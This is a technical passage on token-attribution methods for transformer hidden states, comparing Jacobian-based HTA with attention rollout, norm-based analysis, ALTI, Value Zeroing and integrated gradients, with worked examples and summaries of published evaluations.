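Saturation can reverse the order of the shares. Suppose a hidden coordinate equals *w* plus 0.01 times a number from token 1, while token 2 sets the gap. The derivatives are 0.01 and 0.0025, so token 1 has a share of 80% and token 2 has 20%. But lowering token 1's number by 6 moves the coordinate by 0.06, while lowering token 2's by 6 moves it by 0.4975. Measured by these changes, token 2's share is 89%. HTA may therefore give very little weight to a word whose main role is to direct a head's attention firmly to one place.

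### Normalisation and attention

As noted earlier, lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalised version (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). For *c* > 0,

$$\mathrm{norm}(cx) = \mathrm{norm}(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to *c* at *c* = 1 gives

$$J(x)\,x = 0.$$

The Jacobian itself is nonzero because changing the direction of *x* changes the output. For the version that only divides by the root mean square, the input (3, 4) gives the output (0.85, 1.13), and the Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 0.28. But multiplying the Jacobian by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). The input's contribution, measured as Jacobian times input, is therefore zero, even though the output depends entirely on the input.

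Multiplying the block by the embedding is the obvious way to measure how much a token contributes, but it fails for BERT when the unnormalised embeddings are the source. BERT normalises the embeddings before the first layer, so every hidden state depends on an embedding only through its normalised version. The product is therefore zero for every token at every layer, and gradient times input is also zero for any output score. HTA avoids this because it never multiplies by the embedding.

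Starting from the normalised embeddings removes that first zero, but each layer contains further normalisations. The three-token network shows their effect when we normalise its hidden state:

| What the score measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the block | 37.7% | 44.5% | 17.8% |
| Norm of block times input | 35.2% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Norm of the block, after normalising | 10.6% | 66.6% | 22.9% |
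| Norm of block times input, after normalising | 11.5% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, with the normalisation's divisor held fixed | 35.2% | 31.6% | 33.2% |

In the fourth row, the three vectors used to compute the percentages add up to zero, although the normalised hidden state is (1.40, −0.19). Token C gets exactly half because its vector must cancel the other two. Holding the divisor fixed restores the original amounts.

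Attention breaks the sum in a different way. In the small attention head worked out earlier, the inputs were 1 and −1 and the derivatives were 1.511 and −0.091. Multiplying and adding gives 1.602, more than twice the head's actual output of 0.762. The excess comes from the response of the attention weights. In the notation used for that head, the sum of all blocks times their inputs is

$$\sum_m J_{rm}\,x_m = o_r + 2\sum_i \alpha_{ri}\, s_{ri}\,(v_i - o_r).$$

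The last term is zero when the scores and the values are unrelated, but not when a head gives its highest scores to tokens with similar values. So even before normalisation, Jacobian times input doesn't divide the output into parts that sum to it.

### How far Jacobians carry in trained models

Whether these failures matter in practice depends on how curved real networks are over realistic distances. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a Jacobian computed for some words predicts what a model does with others. They gave the language model GPT-J prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the" and took two vectors from it. One was the hidden state *s* of the subject's last token at an intermediate layer, and the other was the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". They averaged the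 Jacobian between the two over eight subjects to get a matrix *W*, averaged the constant terms to get *b*, and used

$$\beta W s + b$$

to predict the final hidden state for new subjects. With β = 1, this is the ordinary linear approximation, averaged over the eight examples.

The test covered 47 relations, such as which sport a person plays or which city is a country's capital. Hernandez and colleagues counted how often the linear map and the full model had the same top prediction. On average, the two agreed 43% of the time with β = 1, 59% with β = 2.25, and 17% with β = 0, where only the constant remains. Agreement varied widely between relations. It was over 60% for almost half of them, but no linear method exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, even though GPT-J named many of them correctly.

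β has to be above 1 because the Jacobian underestimates how far the output moves. Hernandez and colleagues confirmed this for four relations by adding up the true Jacobian along the straight line between two subjects' hidden states, which gives the actual change. It was between 2.5 and 4.3 times the predicted change. They suggest layer normalisation as a likely reason. It doesn't pass on changes of scale, so a Jacobian can predict the direction of a change correctly but not its size.

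If the error were the same factor for every token, it would cancel in HTA's shares. But the factor was 2.5 for sports and 4.3 for guessing a birthplace from a name, and it may also differ between tokens in the same sentence.

The linear approximation is more likely to hold in this experiment than in HTA, because the experiment starts from a hidden state partway up the network. When Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's embedding instead, agreement was low. Nonlinearity isn't the only reason, since the embedding of a name's last token contains nothing about the first name, and the layers in between add most of the facts about a person. But the low agreement is still relevant to HTA, which differentiates through those same layers.

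More recent work finds the same spread in a newer model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and found 87.5% agreement for capital cities and 7.5% for a person's father. These figures flatter the linear map somewhat, because they include the subjects used to fit it, and the researchers chose the layer and β on the same data. Rohweder and colleagues also rewrite the prediction in a way that explains the role of β:

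$$\operatorname{mean}_i\left[f(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\right].$$

Here *f* is the model's computation and the $s_i$ are the example subjects. Only the second term depends on the new subject. If that term is too small, the average answer dominates, and the map returns nearly the same word for every subject.

The approximation can also match the model's top word often without being accurate. Rohweder and colleagues found that the linear map did better than they expected on relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name. When the relation was a person's university, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well by always giving that word. These agreement rates therefore probably overstate how well the approximation predicts the whole vector, which is what matters for a hidden state.

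*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, multiplying the hidden state by the average Jacobian modelled relations between forms of a word nearly as well as also adding a constant term. A Jacobian seems to describe a hidden state's contribution better for some computations than for others.

### Where gradients miss large effects

Errors in size matter less if the approximation still identifies the right tokens. The best evidence on this comes from work on a model's internal components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing one component's activation with its value on another prompt. The estimate is the difference between the two activations times the gradient of the model's loss. They compared it with the effect of actually making the replacement in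 Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name Barcelona's country in one and Beijing's in the other.

Of the shortcuts Kramár and colleagues tried, the gradient estimate was the best at finding the most important components, and it was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments. But it gave very low scores to some components with large effects. Many of these were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight, as one would expect from saturation. The researchers fixed most of these cases by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

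Cancellation caused other misses. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the linear approximation overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues used a method they call GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It takes one extra backward pass per layer. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on the next. HTA's averages over a dataset should likewise be more trustworthy than the shares in a single sentence.

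Kramár and colleagues looked mostly at small components, such as single neurons and the vectors inside one head. They cite a conjecture that gradient estimates get worse for larger units, like a full hidden state, because a larger change has more nonlinear effects. If this is right, HTA would be among the harder cases, because an input embedding is a full vector that every layer processes.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error in five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. If *M* is the output score and δ the change in an activation, the largest part of the error is normally

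$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, which describes how the gradient itself changes. One might hope to estimate this from the curvature of the neuron where the change occurs. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

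This is consistent with the success of recalculating the softmax, because the softmax comes after the queries and keys and so responds to changes in them. But it means that inspecting the activation functions near the token isn't enough to judge an approximation. The test has to include all the layers up to the hidden state.

### A test for a particular hidden state

None of these studies moved an input embedding and compared the predicted and actual movement of a hidden state in a middle layer, which is the approximation that HTA relies on. Fortunately, the comparison takes only a few passes through the network. We pick a token and a replacement word, move the embedding part of the way from one to the other, and see how far the hidden state moves:

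```
d = embedding of the new word - x[i]     # same position and segment
p = J[i] times d                         # one forward-mode pass

for t = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1:
    actual = h(x with x[i] + t*d) - h(x)
    error[t]  = length of (actual - t*p) / length of actual
    ratio[t]  = length of t*p / length of actual
    cosine[t] = cosine of the angle between actual and p
```

The ratio measures errors in size, and the cosine measures errors in direction. A ratio of 0.4 with a cosine of 0.95 would match what Hernandez and colleagues found: the Jacobian predicts a change in roughly the right direction but underestimates its size. A low cosine is more serious because rescaling can't correct the direction.

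For small steps, the error should shrink in proportion to *t*. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code, or the step is so small that rounding error dominates. Using 64-bit numbers usually fixes the rounding problem. At *t* = 1 the test replaces the word completely, so the actual change is also an ablation result.

The two-key example shows what the output might look like. Here the step is the reduction in the score gap, and *t* = 1 corresponds to closing the gap of 6:

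| *t* | Reduction in the gap | Predicted fall in *w* | Actual fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.00026 | 5% |
| 0.17 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.0074 | 0.0450 | 84% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0148 | 0.4975 | 97% |

If we accept errors of up to 20%, the approximation holds for a reduction of about 0.4, or 7% of the way. A paper that uses HTA could report the equivalent figure for each layer of its own model, such as the median fraction of the distance between two words at which the error passes 20%. Later layers will probably have smaller fractions, because the change has passed through more nonlinear steps.

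Gradients tend to miss large effects, so testing only the tokens with the highest shares would overlook the most likely errors. It's better to also test some tokens with low shares, and to try several replacement words for each token.

A second test checks the shares themselves. We add a random vector of length *r* to one token's embedding, measure how far the hidden state moves, and repeat this with perhaps 20 random vectors. The token's score is the root mean square of these distances, and dividing each score by the sum over all tokens gives the shares for changes of size *r*. When *r* is very small, these shares match HTA with the Frobenius norm, apart from sampling error. We can then increase *r* towards the typical distance between two word embeddings and check whether the ranking of tokens stays the same. For a sentence of 58 tokens, each value of *r* takes 1,160 forward passes, which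 cover the hidden states at every position and layer.

The approximation can do badly on the first test and still do well on the second. If it underestimates every token's effect by the same factor, the shares stay correct. The errors can also be modest on average but concentrated in a few tokens, so most shares are fine and a few are badly wrong.

### Repairs that use more than one point

When the tests fail, there are several ways to replace the single derivative. Most of them also change the question:

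| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| HTA | How sensitive is the hidden state to each token near this input? |
| Average over noise | How sensitive is it, on average, in a neighbourhood of a chosen size? |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from a chosen baseline to this input belongs to each token? |
| Second-order correction | How far does the hidden state move if this token changes to that one? |
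| Frozen nonlinearities | How much does each token supply, given the attention weights and scales the model used here? |

To average over noise, we add random vectors to the embeddings, compute the blocks each time, and take the mean. In the two-key example, noise in the gap with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average derivative from 0.0025 to 0.0040, and a standard deviation of 3 raises it to 0.026, because the noisy gaps sometimes fall on the steep part of the curve. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise, and no amount is a neutral choice. As with the Jacobian lens, opposite effects cancel if we average the blocks before taking the norm, so averaging the squared norms is better.

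The straight line along which integrated gradients average the derivatives can start from any baseline $x'$, such as a sequence of padding tokens, rather than from zero. For a hidden state,

$$h(x) - h(x') = \sum_i \bar{J}_i\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \bar{J}_i = \int_0^1 J_i\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

The sum is exact for a smooth network, by the same theorem that Hernandez and colleagues used to check their Jacobians. In the two-key example, the derivatives at the midpoints of five equal steps predict a fall of 0.498, which is almost the true value. The norm of each averaged block still measures sensitivity, while the norm of each term in the sum is closer to measuring how much a token contributes.

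The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline, and the points along the line aren't sentences the model has ever processed. In BERT, the common all-zero baseline fails if the line starts from the unnormalised embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by *t* doesn't change its normalised version, so the hidden state stays the same along almost the whole line and then changes abruptly just before *t* reaches zero. Twenty evenly spaced points between the two ends would give every token a score of almost exactly zero. A baseline of real tokens avoids this problem.

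Zhang and Wang's correction keeps the original question about a particular change and adds the second-order term to the estimate. It takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert \nabla M \cdot \delta \rvert}.$$

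A score far below 1 suggests that the gradient is adequate, and a score near 1 or higher means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For closing the gap of 6, the score is 3.0, which correctly indicates a large error. The correction raises the predicted fall only from 0.015 to 0.059, while the true fall is 0.4975. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives a much closer prediction of 0.488.

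On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang's five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of that size. On smaller models, where they could run both methods, theirs was at least as accurate and took less computation. Their formulas apply to a single output score. For a hidden state, the second-order term is a vector, the second derivative of $h(x + t\delta)$ with respect to *t*. Two nested forward-mode passes can compute it. The score $\tilde{R}$ would then compare the lengths of two vectors, as HTA does.

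### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The last approach gives up on predicting changes and aims for an exact division of the hidden state. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs the model normally but treats certain numbers as constants when differentiating. These are the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights after the softmax, and the nonlinear factor in each feed-forward block. With those fixed, what remains is linear in the embeddings, and the resulting blocks $J_i^{+}$ satisfy

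$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i,$$

where *y* is the model's final hidden state.

On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden compared the two sides for several Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The relative error was about one in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the true output. The same procedure also reproduces the output of every layer, including the hidden states in the middle of the network.

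Freezing solves the problems with amounts described above. With a fixed divisor, the normalisation of (3, 4) multiplies both numbers by 0.283, and the Jacobian times the input gives the output. In the small attention head, the contributions become 0.881 and −0.119, which correctly add up to 0.762.

The equation depends on the model having no added constants. Golden chose models whose linear maps have none. BERT has them in its linear maps and its normalisations, so the tokens' parts would add up to the hidden state minus a remainder that can't be attributed to any token.

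An exact sum at one input also doesn't make the frozen blocks better at predicting what happens at other inputs. Golden notes that the blocks can be extremely different a short distance away. Replacing a word also changes the attention weights and divisors, and the frozen blocks leave out those changes. In the saturation example, a token that affects the output only by setting the score gap would get a frozen score of zero, although replacing it could halve the attention weight. The ordinary derivatives or the second-order correction are better for estimating what would happen if a word were different.

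The division is also not unique. The feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 multiply two vectors, both of which depend on the input. Suppose one factor is 2 and comes only from token A, and the other is 3 and comes only from token B. Golden's rule freezes one factor. If it freezes A's factor, token B gets credit for the whole product of 6. Freezing B's factor instead would give all 6 to token A, and the contributions would still add up exactly to the product. Multiplying ordinary derivatives by the inputs would credit each token with 6, for a total of 12, if each factor is proportional to its token. No calculation can settle how to divide a product between its factors, so a claim about how much each token contributes to a hidden state needs to include the rule used to divide it.

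## Checking the scores against attention, ablation and vector decomposition

Nobody knows the true contribution of each token to a hidden state in a trained model, and dividing a product between its factors is one instance of this problem. Researchers can read every weight in BERT, but the weights don't give the correct values for HTA's shares. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) acknowledges that no evaluation of such scores is definitive, because there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model. Researchers can check the shares by comparing them with another measure or by trying the method on a model whose answer they already know.

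The easiest tests to construct are those where a token's contribution is known to be zero. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, later tokens contribute nothing. In the earlier example *e* = (*A* + *B*) − *A*, token *A* contributes nothing, but multiplying shares layer by layer gives it a nonzero score. Such tests catch bad methods and programming errors, but they only check which tokens contribute, and most questions about mixing are about how much each one contributes. Even in the three-token network, where we know every number, the four measures compared below disagree about which token contributes most.

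The scores can also be checked on a trained model, using a task in which one word decides the answer. Mohebbi and colleagues took 4,276 sentences from a benchmark of grammatical contrasts. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends only on "pictures". Pretrained BERT chose correctly 96% of the time on such sentences, so information about the decisive word must usually reach the gap by the last layer. But we can't tell from the task when it arrives or by what route. If the information first moves to "Martha" and from there to the gap, a correct score for a late layer should favour the position of "Martha", and a test that accepts only "pictures" would mark it wrong.

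### Attention within a single head

Pascual and colleagues used attention weights as the reference. They ran the pretrained BERT-Base on 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI (63,456 tokens). They kept only examples of at most 64 tokens, because a head's output determines its attention weights only up to that length. For each head and token, they correlated the attention weights with gradient shares for the head's output. They computed these shares twice, first for the vectors entering the layer and then for the input embeddings.

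Pearson's correlation measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only their ranks.

| Source of the shares | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors entering the layer | Above 0.85 for 90% of heads, and above 0.7 for all but two | Above 0.95 for 75% of heads, and below 0.9 for only four |
| Input embeddings | Below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, with a median below 0.25 in the last four | Median below 0.7 at layer 3 and below 0.25 at the last layer |

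Pascual and colleagues conclude from the first row that HTA accurately represents the flow of information within a head, and they describe this as validating the method. But the agreement is partly built into the algebra. For every token except the querying one, the head's Jacobian block derived earlier is the attention weight times a matrix, so the norm of the block is the attention weight times the norm of that matrix. The shares will follow the attention weights unless the matrices differ a lot in size. An example with five tokens shows how much they can differ:

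| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Norm of the matrix | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gradient share | 44.8% | 37.3% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The matrices differ by a factor of three and token 4's share is more than twice its attention weight, but the Pearson correlation is 0.91 and the Spearman correlation is 0.90. Correlations like those in the study can therefore occur even when individual percentages have large errors.

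The check is still informative. In the small head worked out earlier, one token's share fell to less than half its attention weight because the attention weights respond to the inputs. The study shows that such effects rarely change the ranking in BERT's heads, and the check would also have exposed a serious mistake in the code. Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the error of the first-order approximation. However, even an exact derivative would differ from the attention weight, because it includes how the weights respond to the inputs.

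High agreement with attention weights inside one head doesn't validate contribution shares traced through 12 layers. The single-head test involves no feed-forward blocks, residual connections or normalisations, and it doesn't require a linear approximation to hold across several layers. Attention weights are also an imperfect reference, because they leave out the size of the value vectors they multiply.

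### The same heads traced back to the input

The second row of the first table shows that attention in BERT's later layers is a poor guide to which input tokens a head's output is sensitive to. Pascual and colleagues attribute this mismatch to mixing, and their averages over relative positions illustrate how it could arise. In the early layers, heads attend mostly to preceding tokens, and three heads in layer 2 give almost no attention to following ones. In later layers, most heads attend more to following tokens. German and Arabic versions of BERT show the same reversal.

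The shares traced back to the input are spread much more evenly over preceding and following tokens, especially after layer 4. Pascual and colleagues explain that the later heads attend to following positions, but the vectors there already contain a lot of preceding context, which evens out the shares. Someone who looked only at the attention in layer 10 could wrongly conclude that its heads collect information mainly from the words that follow.

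Individual examples also support this. Some heads attend almost entirely to the separator and classification tokens, but their contribution shares spread over the whole text, apparently because the separator's hidden state has already absorbed general context. These heads may therefore still collect useful information. By contrast, when a head attends only within one sentence of a pair, its shares also stay within that sentence, though only up to layer 4. The early layers seem to collect context within each sentence and the later ones across both.

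The mixing explanation is plausible, but the falling correlation doesn't prove it, because the shares would also differ more from the attention weights if the linear approximation got worse with depth. The two measures should differ in deep layers anyway, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is error. Abnar and Zuidema found that the effect of replacing words stops matching attention after the first layer. This supports the mixing explanation without using gradients, although it concerns effects on predictions rather than hidden states.

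### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's rollout averages the heads in each layer, then multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. For each pair of positions, this is equivalent to multiplying the weights along every route between them and adding up the products.

Rollout gives the residual connection a weight of one half in every layer. This is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. Suppose we take the attention weights from "old dogs sleep" and add a residual connection of varying strength. The contributions to the final vector of "sleep" become:

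| Weight of the residual connection | "old" | "dogs" | "sleep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5, as in rollout | 13.5% | 31.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 15.8% | 82.0% |

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures the strength of mixing directly, dividing the length of the vector that attention brings in from other positions by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own part. This ratio was well below one half in BERT-like models, so rollout exaggerates the mixing in each of their layers.

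In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) make a similar correction for text generators. They estimate the strength of attention relative to the residual connection separately for each layer, using an ordinary forward pass. They then compare rollout with influence measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens, across 30 model-dataset combinations. The average Wasserstein distance between the rollout and measured profiles (roughly, how far influence must shift along the text to make them match) was 0.62 for attention without a residual connection and 0.09 for the corrected version. Fixing the residual connection at one half did about as badly as leaving it out.

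These profiles are averages over many texts and show how influence depends on position. A good match suggests that rollout describes the typical pattern, such as the extra influence of tokens near the beginning and end. It doesn't show that rollout identifies the right word in a particular sentence.

Rollout has a further problem when it scores particular words in text generators. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts the routes by which a token can reach the final position when each layer can only pass information forward. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the final position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout adds up all the routes, so early tokens can score highly just because they have more of them.

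In Jin and colleagues' tests, rollout scores had correlations of −0.91 to −0.54 with a token's closeness to the answer position, so rollout mostly ranked earlier tokens higher. Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each token. For the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, so the same count of routes doesn't apply to it.

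### Measuring the length of each token's vector

Attention weights also don't measure the size of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a separator a weight of 0.9 and a word a weight of 0.1, but the separator's value vector has length 0.1 and the word's has length 3. The separator adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the word adds one of length 0.3, so the word contributes more than three times as much.

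Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, call the remedy norm-based analysis, which their group introduced in 2020. The output of the attention heads at position *i* is a sum with one vector for each position *j* (plus a constant):

$$\sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j),$$

where $f^h$ applies the value map of head *h* and its part of the map that combines the heads. The score of *j* is the length of its vector. In this step there are no derivatives, and one forward pass gives all the vectors.

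The group's 2021 work extends the sum through the residual connection and the normalisation after attention. The residual connection adds the position's old vector to that position's own term in the sum. The normalisation subtracts each vector's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. The method holds this standard deviation fixed, much as Golden does for the whole network.

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues extend the calculation to the second normalisation, at the end of the layer, but leave out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because it isn't linear. Their results depended heavily on where the calculation stopped. They combined the layers by rollout and compared the result with a gradient-based score for the correct class. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the rank correlation was 0.73 with the residual connection alone, −0.21 with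 the first normalisation added, and 0.77 with both normalisations. The learned scales of the two normalisations have extreme values that work in opposite directions, so a measurement between them exaggerates coordinates that the second then shrinks. For the same reason, it is better to measure HTA at the end of a layer than halfway through it.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) then add the feed-forward network. Its activation function *g* acts on a sum $s = \sum_j p_j$ of parts from different positions, and *g* of a sum isn't the sum of *g* of its parts. They divide *g*(*s*) by integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Since *g*(0) = 0, the amount for part *j* is

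$$p_j \int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = p_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

The method multiplies every part by the same factor. If the parts are 3 and −1, BERT's activation function turns their sum, 2, into 1.95, and the parts become 2.93 and −0.98. As with frozen blocks, the parts add up exactly to the output, but they don't predict what would happen if one of them changed.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the feed-forward network's effect by comparing the scores for all pairs of positions before and after it. One minus the rank correlation, averaged over layers, was 0.21 for BERT-Base and 0.15 for GPT-2. The network often strengthened links between parts of one word or expression, such as "soap" and "opera". But the next residual connection and normalisation undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the network was more than twice as long as the network's output, and the normalisation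 shrinks the few extreme coordinates that produced much of the change. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest normalisation scales, one minus the rank correlation fell to 0.09 for BERT-Base and 0.02 for GPT-2.

Leaving out the feed-forward network, as GlobEnc does, is therefore less damaging than one might expect, given that the network holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. The omission is presumably riskier in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-Base, where the cancellation was weaker. HTA includes the feed-forward network in every layer, but only through its local slope.

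### ALTI and the direction of each vector

A long vector doesn't necessarily contribute much to a sum, since it may point in a different direction from the sum. If a hidden state has one coordinate and two tokens add 10 and −4 to it, scoring them by vector length gives them 71% and 29% of the contribution, although the second token reduces the total from 10 to 6.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, score each vector by how close it lies to the sum. Their method, ALTI, starts from the same vectors $T_j$ as the 2021 version of norm-based analysis and uses no gradients. With *y* for the output of the attention block,

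$$c_j = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1\right)}.$$

The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which gives less weight to a few extreme coordinates than the usual Euclidean length does. A vector gets a score of zero if it is no closer to *y* than the zero vector is, so the first token gets 100% in the example of 10 and −4. ALTI then multiplies these layer scores as rollout does, so it can account for opposing vectors within a layer but not for routes that cancel across layers.

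Oh and Schuler's 2023 token-wise decomposition, like DecompX and DePass, avoids that limitation by keeping the tokens' vectors separate. It does this up to the final hidden state of a text generator. A token's score is the change in the next word's probability when that token's vector is removed, so the score measures an effect on the prediction even though the decomposition describes a hidden state.

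### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues' own method, Value Zeroing, is an ablation inside one layer. To find how much position *i* draws on position *j*, they:

1. run the layer normally and keep its output at *i*;
2. set the value vector of *j* to zero in every head, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights as they were;
3. run the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network and both normalisations;
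4. take the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the new output at *i* and the old one.

Dividing each score by the total over all *j* gives shares, as in HTA. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses these shares to trace which context words influence a target word in each layer.

Mohebbi and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed because deleting a token's whole vector would also redirect attention among the other tokens. Their method therefore measures what a position supplies under the existing attention pattern, but it misses a token whose main effect is to redirect attention. The method also leaves the residual connection intact, so a position's score for itself covers only what it receives from itself through attention. That score can't be compared with HTA's share for a hidden state's own token, which includes the residual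 connection.

To compare the measures, we can treat the three-token network as one layer without a residual connection, to which the tokens add (3, 0), (2.5, 1) and (2, −2):

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA (Frobenius norm) | 37.7% | 44.5% | 17.8% |
| Length of the vector | 35.2% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| ALTI | 46.2% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Value Zeroing | 4.5% | 37.0% | 58.5% |

All of these results are correct. Token B's block responds most strongly to a typical small change. Token A adds the longest vector, which is also the closest to the sum. But A's vector points almost the same way as the sum, so removing it mainly shortens the hidden state, and cosine distance ignores length. Removing C changes the hidden state's direction the most. Ignoring length is reasonable if a layer ends with a normalisation, because the normalisation removes differences in length before they reach later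 layers.

### Checks that use the model's prediction

Most published comparisons test these measures against an effect on the model's output. The next table gives results for BERT from three of them. In the first column, Modarressi and colleagues correlate each method's scores with the length of gradient times input for the correct class on SST-2. In the second, Ferrando and colleagues remove up to half of the tokens in each SST-2 sentence, highest-scoring first, and average the drop in the probability of the predicted class. In the third, Mohebbi and colleagues blank out each token in their grammar sentences and correlate the scores with the resulting change in the probability of the correct word. Higher is better in every column.

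| Method | Correlation with gradient times input | Drop in probability | Correlation with blanking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.24 | 0.074 | −0.10 |
| Length of the vectors, attention only | 0.44 | | 0.19 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | | 0.317 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | | | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | | 0.199 | |

GlobEnc scores very well in the first column and very poorly in the third, but the columns differ in both the task and the standard of comparison. The first column measures agreement with gradient times input, which did much worse than ALTI when Ferrando and colleagues removed tokens. A high correlation there may mean only that the two methods share errors. In the third column even the best correlation is low, and it rises only to 0.31 after fine-tuning.

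ALTI leads by a substantial margin in the second column, and it came first on all the datasets and models that Ferrando and colleagues tested. Most of the improvement came from scoring each vector by its closeness to the sum. With the same decomposition and the usual measure of length, this raised the drop on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Switching to the sum of absolute coordinates added another 0.017. However, these drops are evidence about which words the classifier needs, and ALTI doesn't use the classifier on top of BERT. Its scores are therefore the same for every class, and they can match the model's decision only if the hidden state contains mostly information that the decision uses.

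Mohebbi and colleagues also tested single layers, and argue that gradients are unsuitable for layer-by-layer analysis. They trained a simple classifier to tell singular from plural using each layer's hidden state at the gap. They then checked whether the classifier did better in layers where a method gave the decisive word a higher score. Across the layers of pretrained BERT, the correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for the length of the vectors and −0.96 for gradient times input.

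This result doesn't count against HTA, because it comes from gradients through a different part of the network. Mohebbi and colleagues differentiate the score of the correct word with respect to the hidden states in each layer, which measures how much the layers above still depend on the position of "pictures". Those layers depend on that position less once the gap has received the information, so the gradient score should fall as the classifier improves. HTA differentiates the hidden state at the gap with respect to the input, and Mohebbi and colleagues didn't test it. Their other objection, that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector, applies to HTA if one reads the shares as amounts.

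In the most careful of these comparisons, Jin and colleagues also measured how noisy their reference measurements were. They tested four text generators from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families on looking up facts in a prompt and answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with one random token of the same kind, then with another, and measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the right answer. The rankings from the two replacements correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so no score could be expected to match the ranking from a single replacement perfectly.

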